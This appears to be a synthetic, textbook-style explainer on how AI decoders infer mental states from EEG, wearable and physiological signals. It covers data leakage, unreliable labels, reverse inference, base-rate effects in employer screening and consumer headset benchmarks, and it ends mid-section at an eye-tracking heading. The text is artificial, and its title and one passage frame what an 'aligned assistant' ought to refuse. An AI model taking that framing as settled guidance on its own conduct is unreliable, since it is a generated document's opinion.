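# AI inference of mental states from brain and body signals, and which inferences an assistant should refuse

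## How does a machine infer a mental state from a body signal?

Mental inference means drawing conclusions about a person's thoughts, feelings, intentions, abilities or mental health from data about that person. To do this from the brain or body, a machine needs a sensor to record a signal and a decoder, which is a model trained to turn recorded signals into labels, scores or text. The result might be that a driver is drowsy, or that a paralysed patient is trying to say a certain word. Hospitals have recorded some of these signals for decades. The sensors now also come in headbands, earbuds, watches and virtual-reality headsets, and AI models can find patterns in their data that no expert specified in advance. Chile, several US states and the European Union have adopted rules that apply to such data or to conclusions drawn from them.

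Neural data are information obtained by measuring nervous system activity, though laws differ on whether nerves outside the brain and spinal cord count. Physiological data are other measurements of the body, such as heart rate, skin conductance, movement and pupil size. The data subject is the person the data describe. That may be the person asking for the inference, as when a runner checks her own watch, or the asker's employee, patient or spouse.

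### What the sensors measure

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp or in the ear to record the tiny voltages produced when many nerve cells in the brain are active together. It tracks changes from one millisecond to the next, but it locates their source poorly because the skull blurs the voltages. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields produced by the same activity. The skull distorts these fields much less, but they are so weak that the machines normally need a shielded room. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity by several seconds. It can locate activity to within a few millimetres if the person lies still in a scanner.

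Muscle sensing, or electromyography, records the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes on the skin. *Advancements in Sensors and Analyses for Emotion Sensing* describes an experiment by Sato and Kochiyama in which activity in the frowning and smiling muscles varied with viewers' ratings of how pleasant film clips were. An eye tracker, usually a camera with an infrared light, records where the eyes point, when they blink and how wide the pupils are.

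Optical pulse sensing, or photoplethysmography, shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which varies with each pulse of blood. Software uses this to calculate heart rate and heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats. Skin conductance is how easily a small current crosses the skin, and it rises when the sweat glands are active. The branch of the nervous system that readies the body for action drives those glands, so researchers treat skin conductance as a sign of arousal. But the slow-moving part of the signal depends mostly on dryness, hydration and temperature control, according to *A Review on Assisted Living Using Wearable Devices*. The Fitbit Sense 2, the wristwatch in the study plan *Using Wearable Passive Sensing to Predict Binge Eating*, combines a pulse sensor, a skin conductance sensor, a motion sensor and a thermometer.

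These instruments all measure physical quantities, such as voltage, magnetism and reflected light. A machine has to infer a mental state, such as anxiety, from those measurements.

### Five kinds of target

How hard that step is depends on what the decoder has to produce. A passing state, such as sleepiness, changes within minutes or hours, so a decoder can compare the same person's signals at different times. A lasting trait, such as an anxious temperament, stays much the same for years, so the only useful comparison is with other people. A diagnosis, such as depression, is a clinician's judgement that a person's symptoms, their duration and their effect on daily life meet the criteria in a manual. Much of the evidence for that judgement comes from outside any recording session.

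An intention is what a person is about to do or trying to do, such as move a hand. Content is what a thought is about, such as a particular word. The more possible answers a decoder has to choose from, the less likely it is to be right by luck. The chance is one in two if it chooses between "left hand" and "right hand", but far lower if it chooses among the tens of thousands of words in a language.

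Evidence of a temporary state is easily mistaken for evidence of a lasting trait or a disorder. A high stress score one afternoon is at best evidence about the wearer's state that afternoon. Concluding that the wearer is an anxious person would require scores from many afternoons and a comparison with other people who spent theirs in a similar way, and diagnosing an anxiety disorder would require a clinical assessment.

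### From recording to test

Building a decoder involves recording, cleaning, labelling, training and testing. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, for example, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) trained a published neural network to tell patients with dementia due to Alzheimer's disease from patients who complained of poor memory but showed no measurable impairment.

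The recordings came from a memory clinic, where each patient wore a cap with 19 electrodes that took 250 readings a second. The team used the five minutes in which patients rested with their eyes open. The next step, cleaning, removes signals that don't come from the brain, such as blinks, jaw movements and the hum of the mains. The team cleaned the recordings lightly by filtering out the fastest fluctuations, then cut them into two-second pieces, each with 500 readings from each electrode. This gave about 150 pieces per patient. Researchers cut up recordings this way because neural networks need many examples and patients are scarce.

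Cleaning the data often includes putting people's measurements on a common scale. *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 model designs on 19 public datasets of pulse and skin conductance recordings, and rescaled each participant's measurements to that participant's own lowest and highest values. This helps because one person's heart rate at rest can match another's during a brisk walk. A system that uses this method needs some recordings of a new wearer before it can judge that wearer.

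Brookshire and colleagues took their labels from a panel of dementia specialists, who had diagnosed the patients from neurological examinations, memory tests, medical history and laboratory results, without looking at the EEG. Each group had 49 patients, and the researchers gave every two-second piece of EEG its patient's label.

In training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels. Some models receive the raw signal, while others receive features that experts have designed, such as the average heart rate or the number of sudden rises in skin conductance. In 107 of the 114 comparisons that Singh and colleagues ran, the best model used expert-designed features. A newer approach takes a signal foundation model, which is a large model trained on unlabelled recordings from many people, and adapts it to a particular prediction.

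Testing means running the finished decoder on data not used in training. Brookshire and colleagues first used the most common method in their field, which is to shuffle all the two-second pieces and set some aside for testing. The network labelled 99.8% of those correctly. They then ran a cross-person test, which uses only data from people who were not in the training set. Accuracy fell to 53.0%, with a margin of error that included the 50% expected from guessing.

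Two segments of one person's EEG resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's. If the same patient appears in both the training and test data, the network can recognise the patient and repeat their diagnosis without having found any sign of the disease. Statisticians call this data leakage. It inflates accuracy most for traits and diagnoses, where each person has a single label. Brookshire and colleagues also trained a network to detect when a seizure was under way. Testing it on people who were not in the training data reduced accuracy less than it did for diagnosis, from 79.1% to 65.1%, because identifying the patient does not reveal whether a given second contains a seizure.

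Of 63 papers that used deep learning to identify disorders from EEG, Brookshire and colleagues found only 17 that clearly avoided leakage, in which data from the same people appears in both the training and test sets. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* (2026) reports that, in a cohort of 121 children, models built on expert features lost more than 24 percentage points when tested on children they had not been trained on, while a small neural network still reached 72.7%. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (2026) points out that no advance in model design can correct a split that puts the same people in both sets.

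Foundation models are now routinely tested on people whose data they were not trained on, and the survey *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) reports that they have the best results so far on such tests. *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), which compares EEG foundation models and prioritizes tests on unseen people, found that most models beat chance on most tasks, and that natural stimuli, as opposed to simple laboratory ones, were among the hardest to decode. When the researchers kept the foundation models fixed and trained only a simple final layer, just five outperformed EEGConformer, a smaller network built for one task at a time. When they retrained each model in full, seven did.

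A cross-person test does not rule out every shortcut. In the Alzheimer's data, the patients with dementia were on average ten years older than the comparison group, and EEG changes with age. Even if the network had passed the test, it might have been detecting age rather than dementia.

### Where the labels come from

A decoder learns to reproduce labels, so it matters who or what supplied them. The simplest source is the task. An experimenter tells a volunteer to imagine moving the left hand, and the label for the next few seconds is "left". The label is wrong whenever the volunteer's mind wanders, and nobody can check whether this happened.

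Labels can also come from the stimulus, as when an experimenter shows a sad film and labels the recording "sad". Of the 19 emotion datasets that Singh and colleagues assembled, eight take their labels from the stimulus or the task, ten from participants' reports and one from expert observers. One of the eight contains recordings of people lifting a chair, greeting, gesticulating, jumping, walking and running. Singh and colleagues sort all their data into high or low arousal and pleasant or unpleasant feeling. A model trained on that dataset may well distinguish high arousal from low, but arousal there has more to do with exertion than with emotion.

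Stimuli can also fail to produce the intended feeling. *CAST-Phys* (2025), a database of physiological recordings, used videos chosen to produce nine combinations of arousal and pleasantness, then asked 61 participants what they had felt. Their pleasantness ratings were close to what was intended, but their arousal ratings matched less reliably. Videos meant to be both unpleasant and calming left people more aroused than intended, so a decoder trained on the intended labels would have learned to classify those people as calmer than they were.

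Self-report avoids this problem, but it depends on what people notice and are willing to say, and it usually captures single moments. *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* (2025) lists continuous ratings and biological markers as alternatives, but takes its labels from the kind of stress that the experimenters induced and the degree of stress from self-reports.

The label for a diagnosis comes from a clinician, and clinicians disagree. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries. Two doctors given the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. Most doctors (88%) recognised the depressive case, but between 37% and 54% agreed with the reference diagnosis for each of the three schizophrenia cases. Written cases probably make agreement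 look better than it is in a clinic, because every doctor receives identical information. In the field trials for DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, clinicians diagnosed real patients, and their agreement on depression had a kappa of only 0.28, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Disagreement of this kind puts a ceiling on the accuracy that a decoder can show. *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders* gives a simple formula for a test with two classes:

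measured accuracy = κ × true accuracy + (1 − κ) / 2

With a kappa of 0.28, a decoder that was right about every patient would score 64%, because its correct answers would count as errors wherever the doctor was wrong. The formula behind this figure is rough because it treats agreement between two doctors as if it were agreement between a doctor and the truth. If two doctors err independently, each agrees with the truth more often than with the other, and the perfect decoder's score rises to about 76%. The formula also ignores that doctors probably err mostly on difficult patients.

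Random errors in the labels can partly cancel out during training, so a decoder might be more accurate than the doctors who labelled its training data, although no test scored against those doctors' labels could show this. Systematic errors do not cancel out. If the doctors tended to miss depression in older men, the decoder would learn to miss it too, and a test scored against their labels would count those misses as correct.

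### Reverse inference

Most of the research behind these decoders starts with a known mental process and measures its effect on the body, for example by frightening people and recording how their hearts respond. A decoder has to infer the mental process from the body signal. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, named this step reverse inference and criticized how brain-imaging researchers habitually used it. If earlier studies had found area Z active when people engaged in process X, and area Z was active in a new study, the researchers concluded that the people in the new study were engaged in process X. This argument affirms the consequent, like concluding from a wet street that it has rained. It would be valid only if nothing but X ever activated Z.

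Reverse inference can still provide evidence, and Poldrack used Bayes' theorem to work out how much. In the formula, P(X | Z) is the probability of process X given activity in area Z:

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)]

How likely a mental state is, given a brain or body signal, depends on how plausible the state was beforehand and how selectively the signal responds to it. Poldrack tested the common assumption that activity in Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe, means that a person is processing language. In a database of published imaging results, the region was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and 199 of 2,353 that did not (8%). Seeing this activity should therefore raise a 50% estimate that the person is processing language to 69%, and a 10% estimate to only 20%. By a common statistical convention this is weak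 evidence, even though the link between Broca's area and language is one of the best known between a brain region and a mental function.

Popular accounts have ignored the point more than once. In 2011 the *New York Times* published an article by Martin Lindstrom, who had scanned 16 people while they saw and heard a ringing iPhone. He found activity in the insula, a region he associated with love, and concluded that the subjects loved their phones. Poldrack's lecture slides, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, reproduce the reply that he and 44 other neuroscientists sent to the newspaper. They wrote that as many as a third of all brain-imaging studies find the insula active, and that in research on decisions its activity is associated more often with negative emotions than with positive ones. The amygdala presents the same difficulty. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared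 spectroscopy studies* (2025) explains that pictures of fearful faces reliably activate it, but so do learning, surprise and attention.

Poldrack noted that any observable data have this limitation. A raised heart rate, for example, does not show that someone is afraid, because it has many other possible causes. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies of how emotions affect the body. On average, fear raised heart rate by 0.49 standard deviations, anger by 0.52, sadness by 0.36 and happiness by 0.33. None of the bodily changes examined, from blood pressure to sweating, was specific to one emotion, and results for the same emotion varied widely from study to study. Heart rate can also rise without any emotion. *Toward an Understanding of the Psychological Meaning of Physiological Synchrony* (Danyluck, Doyle and colleagues,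 2026) lists threat, joy, mental effort and temperature regulation among the possible causes.

Some researchers are more hopeful. *Wearable-Based Affect Recognition* (2019) draws on an earlier review by Kreibig to argue that emotions have partly specific bodily patterns, such as a faster heart rate in anger and a slower one in sadness without crying. Siegel and colleagues, however, found that sadness raised heart rate on average. They counted all sadness together, which may explain part of the conflict. Separating sadness with crying from sadness without it would not help a wristband much, because the device does not detect crying.

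Context can narrow the range of mental states that a body signal might reflect. Danyluck and colleagues use the word "marker" for a bodily pattern that identifies a mental process within a restricted set of situations. For example, suppose a person is working hard at something that matters to them. If their heart pumps more blood while the vessels relax, they probably feel equal to the task. If the vessels tighten and the heart pumps no more than before, they probably feel threatened. The inference requires both measurements and separate evidence that the person is trying. Danyluck and colleagues write that nobody has clearly established a bodily pattern that identifies one mental state in every setting.

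A decoder improves on informal reverse inference because its builders can measure how often it is right. But they measure only how well it separates the alternatives in its training data. A model trained to tell frightened volunteers from relaxed ones in a laboratory can give only those two answers, so it will label a wearer who is running for a bus as either frightened or relaxed.

### How to measure a decoder

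Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy that guessing would reach in the long run. The chance level is 50% for two equally common answers and 20% for five. In a short test, a guesser can score well above chance by luck.

Suppose a decoder classifies each of 40 trials by whether a person was imagining a movement of the left or the right hand. Guessing by coin toss would get at least 25 trials right with a probability of 7.7%, and at least 26 right with a probability of 4.0%. If researchers accept a result only when guessing would do as well less than 5% of the time, the decoder needs at least 26 correct answers, or 65%. This is a one-sided test because it measures only whether the decoder does better than chance.

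The more trials a test has, the lower the accuracy a decoder needs to beat chance. *From pronounced to imagined* (2025) uses the same calculation to set a threshold of 58.75% for 80 two-way trials, and *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories* gives 56% for 200. With enough trials, a decoder can beat chance convincingly and still be wrong almost half the time. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the researchers ran only one test. If they test 20 useless decoders on 40 trials each, there is about a 56% chance that at least one gets 26 or more right.

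Testing a classifier on few people can give a misleading accuracy, just as testing it on few trials can. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites experiments by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers reached 70% accuracy on small datasets with two meaningless labels. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* reports that a classifier trained and tested on brain scans from 1,868 people, half of them with depression, was 61% accurate. When the researchers drew samples of 20 from the same pool, as a small study would, some gave an accuracy of 95%. Small studies are more easily published when their samples happen to give high accuracy, which would explain why published accuracies tend to fall as studies grow. A large test set protects against this error.

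Accuracy also misleads when some answers are more common than others. Siegel and colleagues trained a classifier to name the emotion behind 241 sets of bodily measurements from published experiments, with six categories to choose from. It was right 31.5% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. But 75 of the 241 cases were anger, so always answering "anger" would have been right 31.1% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by calculating the share of correct answers within each category, then averaging those shares with equal weight. The classifier's balanced accuracy was about 25%, compared with 17% for guessing or always answering "anger".

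A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Most decoders produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a flag. A lower threshold flags more of the people who have the condition, but also more of those who do not. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

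A high AUC doesn't indicate where to set the threshold or how common the condition is. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (2026) adds that it is also a poor guide to calibration. In a well-calibrated model, for example, 30% of the people assigned a 30% risk turn out to be ill. The same review reports that psychiatric models have rarely been tested on data from a different source (external validation).

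For someone a test has flagged, the most important number is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition. It depends heavily on how rare the condition is. Suppose an employer uses a decoder with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity to screen 1,000 workers, 5% of whom have depression. The decoder would be expected to flag 40 of the 50 workers with depression and 190 of the 950 without it, so about 17% of the flagged workers would have depression.

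| | Have depression | Do not have depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The decoder flags 40 of the 50 workers with depression and 190, or a fifth, of the 950 without it. Its positive predictive value is 40 out of 230, or about 17%, so about five of every six flagged workers do not have depression. The decoder is still 80% accurate, but a program that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate. In a study with equal numbers of patients and healthy volunteers, the same decoder would have a positive predictive value of 80%, so a model that does well in the laboratory can be a poor screening tool.

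The 80% is close to what studies report with much better equipment than an employer would have. *The diagnostic performance of machine learning*, a meta-analysis of studies that used fMRI to tell people with major depression from healthy volunteers, reports a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.79 and an AUC of 0.86. Real workforces are harder to sort than the groups in those studies, because they include people who are grieving, sleeping badly or ill with something else. An aligned assistant is a general-purpose AI model that serves its user without wronging others. When an employer asks for a screen like this one, those others include the 190 workers it would wrongly flag.

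## What can consumer EEG reveal?

Consumer EEG devices record with a few dry electrodes and send the signal to a phone or a company's servers, where software turns it into scores for sleep, focus or calm. Good evidence supports the sleep scores. Decoders can also usually distinguish hard mental work from rest. Emotions are much harder to recognise in people outside the training data. The winners of a 2025 competition to predict mental health problems barely beat guessing the average, even with laboratory recordings.

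### The devices

The Muse S, from the Canadian company InteraXon, is a cloth headband with two electrodes on the forehead and two behind the ears. The newer Athena version also has four auxiliary channels, according to Muse's comparison chart, and optical sensors that track blood oxygen in the brain. Emotiv sells headsets with five or 14 channels and earphones with two. Its Insight headset led to a 2023 judgment by Chile's Supreme Court.

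Neurable began taking orders in October 2026 for the Neurable One, a $499 pair of headphones with 12 EEG channels in the ear cushions. IT之家's *Neurable One头戴式耳机发布* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists scores for calmness, cognitive load, cognitive speed, focus and wakefulness. Neurable computes the scores in its cloud and keeps the data for up to 18 months unless the user asks it to delete them. It does not sell the headphones as a medical device. Pero (2026), in *Neurable’s Wireless Headphones Track How Close Your Brain Is to Burnout*, describes another score, "capacity", for how much a wearer can focus before burning out. The headphones take readings whenever someone wears them, while earlier models recorded only during sessions.

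Research caps often have 64 or 128 electrodes, and a technician usually applies gel to improve contact with the skin. *Toward Scalable Access to Neurodevelopmental Screening* (2025) cites work by Krigolson and colleagues in which a Muse headset cut set-up time from 60 minutes to 10 and cost from $75,000 to $250. However, the headset's signal is noisier, its electrodes are in fixed positions, and its Bluetooth link adds a delay. In *Consumer-grade EEG-based Eye Tracking* (2025), researchers watched the signal live and restarted the task when something looked wrong, but still listed 14 recordings with known faults.

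Poor electrode contact may matter more than having few electrodes. In *BrainCodes*, Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou (2026) kept only four electrodes from laboratory recordings, and their model retained 91% of its performance on average. The signals still came from laboratory equipment, so the experiment shows the effect of removing electrodes but not of using dry contacts on a moving head.

### How foundation models learn from unlabelled EEG

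Labelled EEG is scarce because experts have to score it or experimenters have to run a task. Unlabelled EEG is far more plentiful, and most signal foundation models learn from it by masked prediction, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-FM-Compass*, explain. Software cuts the signal from each electrode into short patches, often one second long, and hides some of them. A neural network predicts the hidden patches from the visible ones, and training reduces its error:

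error = average over the hidden patches of (predicted patch − real patch)²

Software can split ten seconds of EEG from four electrodes into 40 one-second patches, hide 20 of them, and train a network to predict the hidden ones. The original recording contains the right answers, so nobody has to label the data. To predict well, the network has to learn regularities such as how long a rhythm lasts and how neighbouring electrodes vary together.

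Researchers then fine-tune the network by adding a final layer that outputs the labels they want, such as sleep stages, and training on a smaller labelled dataset. They can update the whole network or only the final layer.

EEG is very noisy, and Liu and colleagues warn that a network trained to reconstruct the exact waveform may use its capacity to reproduce that noise. Some models instead predict codes, each standing for a typical short stretch of signal.

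| Model | Year | Training data | Parameters | What the network predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | 2024 | 2,500 hours | 5.8 million | Codes |
| CBraMod | 2025 | 27,000 hours | 4 million | Waveform |
| REVE | 2025 | 61,000 hours | 69 million | Waveform |
| BrainCodes | 2026 | 820 hours | 1.9 million | Codes, plus features of artificial bursts |

For BrainCodes, Avramidis and colleagues also added artificial rhythmic bursts to the recordings and trained the network to identify their frequency, length and location. On seven standard tasks, the network scored 60.9% on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, compared with 58.1% for REVE, a model 36 times larger.

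Headset makers build such models too. Liu and colleagues list 55 models, including two from Emotiv. In a press release quoted by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, Muse says it trained its own model on more than 80,000 sessions.

### Do they beat small models?

In *NeuralBench* (2026), Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues at Meta compared six foundation models with eight small networks on 36 tasks, using data from 9,478 people. Most of the tests used people whose data the model had not been trained on. REVE ranked first, but the foundation models were only marginally better overall. CTNet, a small network with 150,000 parameters, came close behind and overtook one of the leading foundation models when the team added more datasets. Liu and colleagues tested models on 13 datasets, holding out one person at a time from training. They also found that small networks trained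 from scratch remained competitive and that larger foundation models were not reliably better.

*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 foundation models with 25 conventional ones on 57 tasks and reached a more favourable result. The foundation models did better than the conventional ones on most tasks. One of the higher-ranked models, HEAR, comes from the same university as the benchmark. The team also trained ten of the networks with and without pretraining. All ten did better with it, by an average of 8.2 percentage points when they could use all the labelled data. With only 2% of the labels, the average gain was 0.4 points. This weakens the main case for foundation models, which is that they help where labels are scarce.

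Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, added two controls that most earlier comparisons lacked. One was the same network with random weights instead of pretrained ones. The other was a basic classifier given only band power, the strength of the signal in five frequency ranges. After full fine-tuning, pretraining raised the average score in 23 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, but only five gains clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. With the networks frozen, no foundation model beat band power at recognising emotions or imagined movements.

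These findings conflict less than they seem to. Chen et al. and Jeon et al. both found that pretraining usually helps after full fine-tuning. But the gain is often so small that a single reported improvement could be noise, and for some purposes a decades-old method works as well.

### Sleep and drowsiness

The best-supported use of consumer EEG is sleep staging. In *Assessing the performance of a portable electroencephalographic sleep monitor* (Lanthier, Foti and colleagues, 2025), 56 adults spent a night in a sleep laboratory wearing a Muse S alongside the clinical sensors. InteraXon's software labelled each 30 seconds of sleep from the headband's data alone, and a technologist scored the clinical recording without seeing those labels. Nine headband recordings were too poor to use. For the other 47 people, the kappa between the software's labels and the technologist's was 0.76.

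Agreement was highest for REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams (0.85), and for waking (0.84). It was only 0.41 for the lightest stage, which people enter as they fall asleep. The headband also recorded an average of 75 minutes of deep sleep, compared with the technologist's 60.

One electrode can be enough to monitor sleep. The meta-analysis *Evaluating the performance of wearable EEG sleep monitoring devices* includes a study of 197 people, most of them with sleep apnoea, in which a single-electrode device reached a kappa of 0.73. However, illness can reduce accuracy. In ten people with Parkinson's disease, a headband with five electrodes detected only 52% of REM sleep.

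In-ear recordings are harder to read. On four-channel recordings from ten people, BrainCodes reached a balanced accuracy of 53% across six classes and REVE reached 42%, where chance is 17%.

Sleep staging works well partly because experts define the stages largely by the shape of the EEG, which leaves the decoder little to infer. None of the targets further down this list is defined so closely by the EEG.

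Software can probably tell a wide-awake driver from a sleeping one, since a headband detects both states well. But a useful drowsiness warning has to come earlier, during the slide into light sleep, where agreement between the Muse's results and the technologist's was lowest.

### Mental effort and attention

A common test of mental effort compares people doing sums in their heads with the same people at rest. On 20-electrode recordings from 36 people, BrainCodes distinguished the two states with a balanced accuracy of 77% (chance is 50%) in people it was not trained on, while the small network EEGNet reached 68%.

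Avramidis and colleagues also tested models on a Muse headband dataset that covers only four people. It has three mental states, so chance is 33%. BrainCodes and LaBraM both scored 82%, which looks better than the laboratory result, but the scores had standard deviations of 10 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. With so few people and such variable scores, the dataset cannot show how well a headband would work for anyone else.

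Success at this task also doesn't establish what the decoder measures. Avramidis and colleagues list the arithmetic recordings under "stress" in their list of datasets but elsewhere describe them as a test of cognitive load. Both labels are reasonable, because people doing sums may concentrate, worry and tense their faces at the same time. A decoder that separates arithmetic from rest could rely on any of these. To sell its output as a focus score, a company would need to show that the score falls when attention lapses during the same activity.

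Cooper (2026), in *Neurable One review*, credits the headphones with helping to maintain focus. Users' experiences like this can't establish whether the score is accurate, because feedback might help people concentrate even if the score is wrong, much as a kitchen timer does.

### Recognising a familiar item

The EEG shows a positive wave called the P300 about 300 milliseconds after a person notices a rare or meaningful item in a series of dull ones. Some forensic researchers have used it to test for hidden knowledge. For example, they show a suspect pictures of several weapons and look for a larger wave after the picture of the weapon used in the crime.

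Krigolson and colleagues showed that the Muse, a consumer EEG headband, can pick up the P300. Detecting it from a single response in a new person is harder. Banville and colleagues' main P300 dataset has recordings from 21 people, each with 60 electrodes, and the task is to tell whether the person has just perceived the item they were waiting for. When systems were tested on people they hadn't been trained on, their scores on P300 and similar tasks were often close to what a program would get by always giving the same answer, which is a balanced accuracy of 50% when there are two classes. Calibrating on the wearer first improves performance, and averaging the responses to many repetitions makes the wave stand out from the noise.

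Even a clear P300 shows only that an item stood out. A weapon may stand out to an innocent suspect who read about it in a newspaper or owns one like it. Someone must also choose the items and control when they appear, so headphones that only record while their owner works cannot run the test. An app that controls a screen could, and in 2012 researchers found that signals from a consumer headset gave hints about its wearers' private information.

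### Emotion, and two ways to inflate a score

Most emotion datasets are recordings of people watching film clips that last from half a minute to several minutes. This design makes it easy for a model to score well for reasons other than recognizing emotion.

The data leakage that Brookshire and colleagues found in studies of disorders can also occur in studies that use film clips. If pieces from the same clip are in both the training and test data, a decoder can match a test piece to its neighbours.

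Showing all the items of one kind together causes a related problem, because EEG drifts over minutes as electrodes shift, gel dries and people tire. One team reported that a network could tell from EEG which of 40 kinds of picture a person was looking at. The team had shown each kind in a single block and taken its training and test data from the same blocks, so the network could have succeeded by learning when each piece of EEG was recorded. When Li and colleagues mixed the kinds of picture at random in a 2021 study, the method failed.

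Testing on new clips removes much of this advantage, and testing on new people removes more. SEED is a dataset of people watching positive, neutral and negative film clips, so chance accuracy is 33%. Zheng and Lu reported in 2015 that a standard classifier was right about 84% of the time on new clips from the same person's session. In a cross-person test they published in 2016, a standard classifier was right about 57% of the time. Adapting the classifier to unlabelled data from the new person raised accuracy to about 76%, so a device that adapts to its wearer has a real advantage.

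Scores are lower when there are more emotions to choose from. FACED contains 32-electrode recordings of 123 people watching clips meant to produce emotions such as joy, fear and disgust. Jeon and colleagues used eight emotions, tested on new people and scored the results by macro-F1, which gives each emotion equal weight. Band power scored between 0.17 and 0.22, against a chance level of 0.125, and beat all six foundation models. When the team shuffled the training labels 500 times, the score was never as high as with the real labels. The EEG therefore contains some information about which emotion a clip was meant to produce, but far too little to identify it reliably.

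Jeon and colleagues kept the models frozen in this test and gave them five seconds of signal. Full fine-tuning can do much better. CBraMod's developers reported a balanced accuracy of about 55% across nine emotion categories in people outside the training data. But everyone in the FACED dataset watched the same clips, so a network could learn how brains respond to a particular clip's sounds and cuts, then recognise that clip from a new viewer's EEG. A stricter test would use both new people and new clips. Even that wouldn't reproduce daily life, where events aren't selected to be strongly joyful or frightening.

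### Depression, other diagnoses and personality

Some medical findings are easy to detect in EEG. In a hospital dataset of 2,329 people, REVE separated normal from abnormal recordings with a balanced accuracy of 83%, and BrainCodes did so with 81%. The labels again depend directly on the signal, because clinicians assigned them by judging the EEG itself, whereas a psychiatric diagnosis rests mainly on what patients say and do.

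Small test groups make many results on diagnosis hard to interpret. The depression dataset in *NeuralBench* has 64 people, and Banville and colleagues held out a fifth of them, about 13, for testing. Misclassifying one more person would lower the accuracy by about eight percentage points. In the Alzheimer's dataset that Jeon and colleagues used, the test group was four people. EEGNet averaged an AUC of 0.72 on them and varied widely from run to run. Band power scored at least 0.95, but a result from four people is weak evidence of how well it would work on new patients.

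A much larger test took place in the EEG Foundation Challenge, a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The organisers' plan, *EEG Foundation Challenge* (2025), describes 128-channel recordings from more than 3,000 children and adolescents who had carried out several tasks. Meta's *Reproducing tasks from the EEG Foundation Challenge 2025* explains that entrants in one of the two contests predicted each participant's questionnaire score for externalizing problems, which are problems directed outwards, such as aggression and rule-breaking.

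The organisers divided each entry's typical error by the error of always guessing the average, so a constant guess scores 1 and a perfect prediction scores 0. The 2025 NeurIPS EEG competition's *Final Leaderboard* gives the winning score as 0.978. The best entry therefore reduced the error by about 2%. Squaring the score shows how much of the variation between people remains unexplained:

variation explained = 1 − 0.978² ≈ 0.04

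That is about 4%, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2 between predicted and real scores. Given two randomly chosen participants, a model this good would pick the one with more externalizing problems about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Only three entries scored below 0.99, in a competition that drew 1,183 teams and participants across both contests. Even these results may overstate how well the entries performed, because the organisers admitted that they had forgotten to shuffle the test samples. Neighbouring samples therefore probably came from the same person, and some teams exploited this.

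Predicting reaction times during a visual task went better. The winning score was 0.887, which corresponds to explaining about 21% of the variation. It came from a pretrained foundation model built at KU Leuven in Belgium, according to VSC, the Flemish supercomputer centre. Both results came from the same body of recordings, so noise alone does not explain the failure to predict externalizing problems. Reaction time depends on what the brain is doing at that moment, whereas questionnaire answers about months of behaviour are much more loosely related to a few seconds of EEG.

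Inferring personality from EEG has the weakest support. In 2015 Korjus and colleagues could not predict any of the five main personality traits from the resting EEG of 289 people. With the same methods, they could easily tell whether people's eyes were open or closed, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation for the failure. Newer models might do better, but the result of the 2025 competition gives little reason to expect much from a headband.

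### What EEG gives away unasked

People who share EEG for another purpose may also reveal their age and sex. Banville and colleagues count predicting these among the tasks on which current models are close to the best attainable score. They used recordings from 2,858 people in the same collection of children and adolescents, and tested the models on about 329 people who were not in the training data. Age is probably easier to infer from children's EEG than from adults', because young brains change quickly. The recordings also came from 129-channel caps. A four-electrode headband would reveal less, but sorting users into children and adults doesn't require a precise age.

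EEG also carries information about identity, which makes leakage between recordings of the same person possible. Recognising people is easier within one session than months later, when the electrodes sit differently and the wearer may be tired or ill. Still, Avramidis and colleagues call EEG a biometric signal and advise researchers to treat even the numbers that a foundation model computes from it as identifiable data. Removing the names from stored recordings therefore doesn't necessarily make them anonymous, because if a company also holds a named recording of the same customer, a decoder might be able to match the two.

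## What can eye tracking reveal?

Eye tracking does not require touching the person, and the cameras in most laptops and phones can do it. Gaze is good evidence of what someone is attending to, and it can help clinicians diagnose autism in young children. It is much weaker evidence of personality. Researchers have also linked gaze to sexual preferences, drug use and illness, but a link in a study is often too weak to support a conclusion about one person.

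### What the cameras record

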